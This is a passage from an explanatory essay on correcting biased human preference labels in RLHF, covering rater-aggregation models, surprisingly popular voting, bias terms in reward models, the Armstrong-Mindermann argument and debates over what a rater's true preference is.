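so the method picks the short answer with 80% confidence, although a majority vote would pick the long one.

The method can also correct a bias that only some raters have, because it estimates a separate error rate for each right answer. For example, if a rater chooses the long answer 95% of the time when it is better and 70% of the time when it is worse, a label of "long" is weak evidence, with odds of about 1.4 to 1, while a label of "short" is much stronger, at 6 to 1. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when raters have different patterns of error. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which allows for some items being harder to label than others.

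A bias that most raters share can make the method fail. Suppose ten raters judge many pairs, and the longer answer is better in half of them. Seven raters always choose the longer answer, and three read carefully and always choose the better one. The majority vote picks the longer answer every time. When the method uses these votes as its guesses at the true labels, it rates the seven as always right and the three as no better than chance. It therefore ignores the only accurate raters, and another round doesn't change the result.

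The analyst could also run the loop from several starting guesses and keep the result that makes the observed labels most probable. Whether this helps depends on how the analyst records the labels. If the categories are "long" and "short", the model can describe the seven as choosing "long" whichever answer is better. For each pair, the observed labels are then four times more probable if the three careful raters are right than if the seven are, so the analyst would find the right answers.

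If the categories are "first" and "second" and the order is random, the model cannot represent a bias toward longer answers. Under the model, the three raters can be right only if the other seven guessed at random and happened to agree on every pair. That makes the observed labels 16 times less probable per pair than if the seven are right, so the analyst would trust the wrong raters. The same can happen with any shared bias that the categories don't capture, such as a bias toward confident answers, because the model assumes that raters' errors are independent given the right answer and so counts agreement caused by a shared bias as evidence of accuracy.

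*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) similarly predicts that methods which weight raters by consensus will do badly when unreliable raters outnumber reliable ones. It also suggests that the problem may be milder in tasks with many possible responses, because unreliable raters will give scattered answers instead of forming a false consensus. Pairwise comparison is the worst case because it has only two possible responses, so everyone who errs gives the same one.

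The method also assumes that each item has one right label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that even later versions that allow for subgroups of raters keep this assumption, which suits medical diagnoses better than matters of judgement. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three raters decided whether comments in several Arabic dialects were sexist, and researchers tested language models against the majority label. The models' errors were concentrated on comments that had divided the raters. On those comments, a model that agreed with the dissenting rater was marked wrong, even though the label reflected only a two-to-one vote. Removing raters for inconsistency also risks discarding real opinions.

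### Asking raters to predict one another

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find the right answer when only a minority knows it. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% of people wrongly say yes. They expect few people to disagree, so they predict that 90% will say yes. The other 40% know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect many people to get it wrong, so they predict that 75% will say yes. The average prediction is 84% for yes and 16% for no. Since 40% said no, more than the predicted 16%, the surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct.

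The researchers tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks at auction. MIT News reports that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence. PsyPost quotes Seung calling it "elitist", in the sense that it is meant to identify people with expert knowledge without anyone deciding in advance who they are.

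The method can correct a shared bias if some raters avoid the error and expect others to make it. An editor who dislikes padding, for example, may well predict that most people will choose the padded answer. But raters can't predict a bias that nobody knows about. The shoppers who judged four identical pairs of stockings denied that position had affected them, so they would probably have predicted that about 25% would choose each pair. Since 40% chose the right-most pair, the method would have selected it as the best.

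Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for judgements of artistic merit as well as for facts. It is harder to justify for personal tastes. Suppose 30% of raters prefer the short answer about sleep, but people expect only 20% to. The short answer is surprisingly popular, so the method would choose it even though 70% of raters prefer the long one.

### Modelling a known bias

Another approach is to write the bias into the statistical model. An analyst can add a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the chance of choosing the long answer becomes

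P(long) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + g)))

where q is how much better the long answer is on its merits and g is the effect of its extra length. After estimating g from many pairs of answers, the analyst sets it to zero and recalculates who would have won.

In the earlier example, raters choose the long answer 57% of the time, which corresponds to q + g = 0.3. If the estimated effect of length is 0.5 and all of it is bias, then q is −0.2 and the long answer should get only 45% of the labels once the bias is removed. But some of the effect may be a real preference for the advice that longer answers tend to contain. If only half of it is bias, the corrected difference is 0.05 and the long answer still wins. The labels fit both assumptions equally well. Correcting for position in the same way is safe, because hardly anyone prefers an answer because it is on the left.

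Horter and colleagues avoid estimating the size of each bias. They have a language model read each comparison and estimate the probability, D, that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label then gets its own value of the consistency parameter β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the estimated chance of bias at which a label starts to lose influence, and k is how sharply it loses it. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a label with a 10% chance of being biased gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02, which leaves it with hardly any effect on the reward model. The estimate depends on both the question and the answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a common trap keeps full influence.

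They tested this on questions designed to trigger biases. In one well-known question, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. The researchers paired the correct answer to each question with the biased one and generated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

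| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with fixed β | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. With fixed weights, it learned to give the biased answer almost every time. A majority vote could not have prevented this, because the correct labels were in the minority.

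How well the correction works depends on the judge that estimates D. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also needed some correct answers to set θ and k, and 20 checked examples of each bias to find out where the judge's answers were reversed. Nearly all the information about which labels to distrust therefore came from outside the labels.

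The labels were also simulated, and every question had a known answer. A judge can use probability theory to recognise the error about Linda, but there is no comparable rule for deciding whether a rater who chose the longer answer about sleep was biased or wanted the extra advice.

### When the model of the rater is wrong

Bias can make preferences easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who departed from rational choice in various ways, such as being too optimistic or thinking only of the near future, and measured how well an observer could work out what each person wanted. If the observer knew the exact form of the irrationality, most kinds could make the person's preferences easier to infer than those of a perfectly rational person.

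In one of their examples, a driver is deciding whether to change lanes in traffic. A rational driver makes the same manoeuvre whether or not they care about speed, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they care about speed, so an observer can infer the preference. Random error can be informative too, because raters' occasional slips show how weak their preferences are.

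This advantage depends on having the right model. When the observer treated systematic errors as random noise, as standard reward models do, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved in 2022 that even a small error in the model of a person can in principle cause an arbitrarily large error about what the person wants. They also found conditions under which the error about what the person wants grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

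Chan and colleagues explain that they simulated people partly because nobody can directly observe what a real person wants. An experimenter could check the inferences against people's own descriptions of their preferences, but those descriptions may also be biased, and correcting them would require the same model that the experiment was meant to test.

### The Armstrong-Mindermann argument

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that we cannot escape this circle without further assumptions. Their argument has five steps.

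1. A person's choices come from what they want together with how they turn wants into choices. The second part, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, includes all the person's biases.
2. An observer sees only the choices. To be generous, the argument lets the observer know what the person would choose in every possible situation, so collecting more data can't help.
3. Any set of choices is compatible with any set of wants. The proof is short: whatever the wants, there is a possible planner that ignores them and makes exactly those choices.
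4. Preferring the simplest explanation does not pick out the right combination of wants and planner.
5. The observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want, or about how they err, that do not come from observing their choices.

The labels about sleep illustrate the third step. Each row of this table gives a 57% predicted chance that the rater will choose the long answer.

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
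|---|---|
| Prefers the long answer by 0.3 | Without bias |
| Prefers the short answer by 0.2 | With a bias of 0.5 towards length |
| Has no preference | With a bias of 0.3 towards length |
| Prefers the short answer by 0.3 | Tends to pick whichever answer they like less |

The fourth step is surprising because scientists routinely choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's choices, so none can be much shorter than a plain description of them. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that description, such as that the person wants nothing and simply acts this way, or that the person wants to make exactly these choices and never makes a mistake.

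A realistic explanation has to be longer because it must include the size of each bias. It must explain, for example, why an arbitrary number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. We can't even tell from simplicity whether a person likes or dislikes something, because reversing both the planner and all the wants produces the same choices and adds only a few characters of code.

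Some parts of this argument are proved and one is a conjecture. The third step is proved, and so is the claim about reversed wants, provided the programming language is reasonable. That condition is needed because someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable". The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which the paper supports with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

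A critic could also object that researchers have evidence besides choices, such as how people read, what they remember and how their brains work. The mouse-tracking experiment, in which raters skipped the later parts of answers, suggests that their labels may miss something. But calling this an error still assumes that the raters would have wanted to take those parts into account, and some may have preferred to spend their time on something else.

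### Repeated questions, stated reasons and shared assumptions

Repeating a question doesn't rebut the argument, since the observer in the argument already knows every choice the person would make. In practice, repetition is useful when combined with an assumption that nobody disputes. For example, showing two answers in both orders exposes errors only because we assume that nobody cares which side an answer is on.

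Raters can also explain their choices. If a rater says "I chose the plan because it mentions seeing a clinician" and we believe them, we can rule out that they chose it just for its length. However, people in the stockings and choice blindness experiments sometimes gave sincere but wrong explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1983 finding by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig that what people say about their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

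Stated and revealed preferences can also conflict. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, note that the preferences PRISM participants revealed in conversation differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. Rodemann and colleagues generally trust explicit principles over observed behaviour, because they think people are fairly good at setting rules for rational choice but bad at following them. They therefore recommend training AI systems on stated rules where possible.

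If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the rule of transitivity implies that at least one of these choices should change, but not which one. No rule of rational choice determines how long an answer about sleep should be. People also disagree about the rules. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about a pair of gambles where a popular combination of choices violates a standard axiom of decision theory. Participants disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

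Shared assumptions do more to reduce the problem. People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing choices alone, and hope that researchers can identify a small set that would be enough. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. They assumed either that people are close to rational or that their wants are known in some tasks. In simulations, this worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the learned planner's inaccuracy outweighed the gain.

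The assumptions are more widely shared for some biases than for others. Almost everyone would agree that position is irrelevant, and that a set of dinnerware can't lose value by gaining intact plates. People agree less about whether a warm tone is a distraction or part of a good answer. Judgements of other people's reasons also vary between cultures. Joan Miller reported in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. A developer who uses one country's assumptions to correct labels from both may remove a real difference in preference.

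### Three accounts of the true preference

Any method of correcting biased labels, even a perfect one, needs a definition of the preference it should recover. In the best-known definition, which the economist John Harsanyi gave in 1977, a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Suppose a rater chose the longer of two answers because it looked thorough, but would have chosen the shorter one if they had known that half of the longer one was padding. By this definition, the rater truly prefers the shorter answer.

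Harsanyi's definition matches how people talk about regret and mistakes, but nobody can observe the fully informed rater. Someone has to guess what that rater would choose, and the guess will depend on the guesser's own assumptions. Learning more can also change a person's preferences too much. A rater who had learned everything about sleep medicine might prefer an answer full of technical terms, which would be useless to the rater as they are now. In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking instead what the informed person would want their actual, uninformed self to want. This avoids the problem but requires an even more complicated guess.

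In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to do without a hypothetical person by keeping people's actual choices as the standard and discarding those made under conditions known to distort them. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. This choice doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car, because we have evidence, independent of the choice itself, that they misjudged where the traffic was coming from. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available.

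This standard often leaves a rater's preference undetermined. Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about sleep twice, once with instructions that mention clarity and once with instructions that mention completeness. Forty choose the short answer both times, 20 choose the long one both times, and 40 switch. If all the labels are pooled, the short answer gets 60%. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, 40 raters prefer the short answer, 20 prefer the long one, and the preference of the other 40 is undetermined, since neither instruction made them misunderstand anything. A developer training a model must still decide how to treat the labels from those 40.

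Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 to the whole project of purifying preferences. They argue that much of behavioural economics treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts how they are expressed. Psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent. Psychologists have found processes of attention, memory and feeling, which need not produce a consistent ranking even when they work properly.

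They consider a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. The customer may not be making an error in either case. They may know all about calories, reason perfectly well, and want cake more when it is in front. Removing every error of fact and logic would then leave a preference that still depends on the display. The rater who prefers short answers when thinking about clarity and long ones when thinking about completeness could be in the same position.

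If Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are right, developers can correct a label only when the labeller made an identifiable mistake, such as overlooking a false statement, though this still covers many cases. A developer can correct the label of someone who missed a wrong date without assuming that the person has a complete inner ranking of answers. The objection applies mainly to methods that treat every departure from a consistent set of latent values as a distortion.

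### Whether correction is paternalistic

A developer who overrides a label is deciding that they know what the rater wants better than the rater does. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism in their own method, where a language model makes the decision. They respond that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational.

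This reply is stronger for some biases than for others. Evidence that people often err in a certain kind of situation doesn't show that a particular rater did. It is also sometimes unclear whether the experiments show a mistake at all. Some psychologists argue that people who hear "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" take the first to mean that she is not active in the movement, in which case the popular answer may not be a mistake.

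Defenders of correction can also argue that no option is neutral. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made this argument about cafeterias and pension plans in *Nudge* (2008). Someone has to decide what goes at the front of the display, so they may as well choose what would make people better off by those people's own standards. A developer who gives every label the same weight has also made a choice, and that choice leaves any shared bias fully in place. But having to choose doesn't make the developer's view of what raters really want reliable.

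Asking the rater avoids much of the difficulty. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this when they explained to participants how someone could profit from their reversed preferences. Most participants then corrected an answer themselves. Two heard the argument and rejected it, which makes it harder to dismiss their answers as slips. But asking raters is slow, and someone who gives in to an experimenter's persuasion does not necessarily understand their own preferences any better.

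### Labels as extension, evidence or authority

How far a developer may correct a label also depends on why they asked for it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. As an extension of the designers, they judge as the designers would with enough time. As a source of evidence, they help establish something the designers do not know, either a fact or what a community thinks. As an authority, they decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects.

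| Role of the label | Example | Suitable raters | What a developer can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | People who judge as the designers would | Anything the designers disagree with |
| Evidence about a fact | Whether a stated dose of medicine is right | People with relevant knowledge | Any error about the fact |
| Evidence about a community | Whether an expression is offensive | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Unrepresentative sampling and misreporting, but not disagreement |
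| Authority | Whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy | A random, representative group | Faults in the procedure, but not the decision |

The examples and types of rater come from Coyne, and the last column follows from the reasons he gives for each role. The Dawid-Skene method suits evidence about facts, where raters who often disagree with the rest may well be less accurate. If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, it would discard the minority's views. Surprisingly popular voting and the language model used to detect cognitive biases have the same limitation.

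Some labels can be corrected without overriding the panel's authority. If a panel's decision changes when two answers swap places on the screen, the panel has not really decided between them, and asking again in both orders respects its authority. A developer who discounts a clear decision because they think it unwise overrides that authority. Coyne concludes that a single rater does not have this authority. A group can have it if the group is representative and the organisation agrees to be bound by its decisions, which few organisations that hire raters have done.

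Published projects differ in the role they give raters, and some mix conflicting roles. Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and selected raters using a cut-off of 75% agreement with their own labels. This treats raters as an extension of the researchers. But the researchers also selected raters partly for their ability to recognise speech that would be sensitive for different groups, which suggests that they wanted raters to provide evidence too. In another 2022 project, Anthropic researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne classifies that project as evidence, though the researchers also discussed hard cases with the raters.

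Unclear roles can distort labels. A rater asked whether an answer is harmful may report company policy, their own view or their guess at public opinion, and the pooled result will mix all three. A company can also shift blame by removing raters who disagreed with its staff and presenting the remaining labels as the public's judgement, so that it seems to share responsibility for a decision it made alone.

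Coyne recommends splitting a broad question such as "Which answer is better?" into parts and collecting judgements on each part in the way that suits it. For the answers about sleep, medical experts could check the facts, the designers could set the tone, and a sample of users could say how much detail they want. Someone must still decide how much each part counts towards the final score. Coyne points out that this decision raises the same question, since the weights could come from the designers, from evidence or from a representative body.

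### Changing how raters are asked

A developer can also change how raters produce labels, rather than correcting the labels afterwards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then said which short path they preferred in each pair they were shown. The researchers therefore knew what the participants were supposed to value.

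People can sensibly compare the paths either by adding up the points scored along each one or by judging how good the decisions were, given where the vehicle could have gone. The paper explains the difference with a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was a mistake either way. Anyone who fits a reward model assuming one standard will misinterpret labels from people who used the other. The researchers tried to move participants towards a chosen standard by showing the relevant number beside each path, training people to calculate it, or rewording the question.

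| Change | People in each condition | Moved labels towards points scored | Moved labels towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then judging the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

Displaying the number is impractical in ordinary labelling, since a developer who could calculate it would not need the labels. Training is practical, but it failed to carry over to a new game when people had to judge the quality of decisions. Participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them. People in the untrained group already tended to judge by the quality of decisions, which also left less room for improvement.

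Rewording the question is the easiest change to make, but its effects are the hardest to predict. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" made labels follow the points scored slightly more closely. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path was likely to lead. The only significant effect was that people judged by the quality of the decisions, which the researchers had not intended. Even the significant results are tentative, because each condition had only nine or ten people and the tests compared labels rather than people.

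The researchers also trained reward models on the labels and checked whether the vehicle then played well. In most cases, it played well more often than with ordinary labels. But when people had learned to judge by points scored and then judged the same game, the vehicle did worse than with ordinary labels, even though these people's labels fitted the assumed standard more closely.

The game also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because its participants had learned what to value. Training could therefore change how they expressed their preferences without changing the preferences. Someone rating answers about sleep has no such fixed scoring. Training that rater to reward brevity may remove a bias towards length, or it may replace the rater's preference with the trainer's. Replacing the preference is acceptable if the labels are meant to extend the designers' judgement, but not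 if they are meant to show what people want. Raters may also adjust their responses without training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their responses would shape a learning system.

Deliberation is a less directive way to change labels. In a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample of people answers questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in moderated groups, questions experts and then answers the same questions again. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues ran one with about 500 American voters over a long weekend. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. The second set of answers is about the closest anyone has come to observing Harsanyi's informed preferences.

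Discussion can also create a bias. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small local groups. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Mixed groups, balanced material and a moderator may prevent this, but then the result depends on who chose the material.

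People who have talked to one another no longer make independent errors. If 500 people deliberate in groups of ten, and discussion leaves a correlation of 0.5 between group members' errors, they provide as much information as about 91 independent raters. Raters who work alone can get some of the benefit of discussion without this loss of information. A developer can give them more time, point out factual errors in both answers, and ask them to reconsider a day later. Recording their labels before and after they reconsider also separates the two senses of "true preference", since the first label is closer to what the rater brought to the task and the second is closer to what the rater thinks on reflection.
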